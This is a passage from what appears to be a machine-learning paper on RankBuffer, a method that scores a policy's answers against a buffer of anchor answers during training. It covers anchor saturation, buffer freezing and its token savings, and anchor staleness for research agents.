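Fixed anchors can become too easy for an improving policy to beat, which probably happened in one *RankBuffer* baseline. That baseline compared each answer with seven fixed Nectar answers and counted the wins. The policy averaged 51.6, below the 53.1 for plain holistic scoring, despite using seven times as many judge calls. In the run with an updated buffer, 82 percent of the anchors in the top tenth of the scale by the end were answers that had beaten every earlier anchor.

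*RankBuffer* itself is less affected when all eight answers land above the top anchor. The judge still ranks them together in the second step, so they don't tie. The method then amounts to joint ranking, and the placement calls add nothing to the ranking.

The evidence on updating the buffer is mixed. Freezing it after the first pass through the data lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0 when the initial anchors were Nectar answers, but raised it from 55.3 to 56.5 when they were the policy's own first answers. Starting with seven anchors instead of four also hurt in the first case and helped in the second. The policy's own answers may make longer-lasting anchors, or these differences may be chance, and we can't tell which from single runs. Freezing reduced token use by 23 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

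The age of the anchors would be a bigger problem for research agents. *RankBuffer* trained on each query four times, 50 steps apart. Yang and colleagues' research runs repeated each query only after more than 500 steps. If the buffer were filled with the policy's own reports on the first pass, it would be used only once by step 1,100, and its anchors would be more than 500 steps old.
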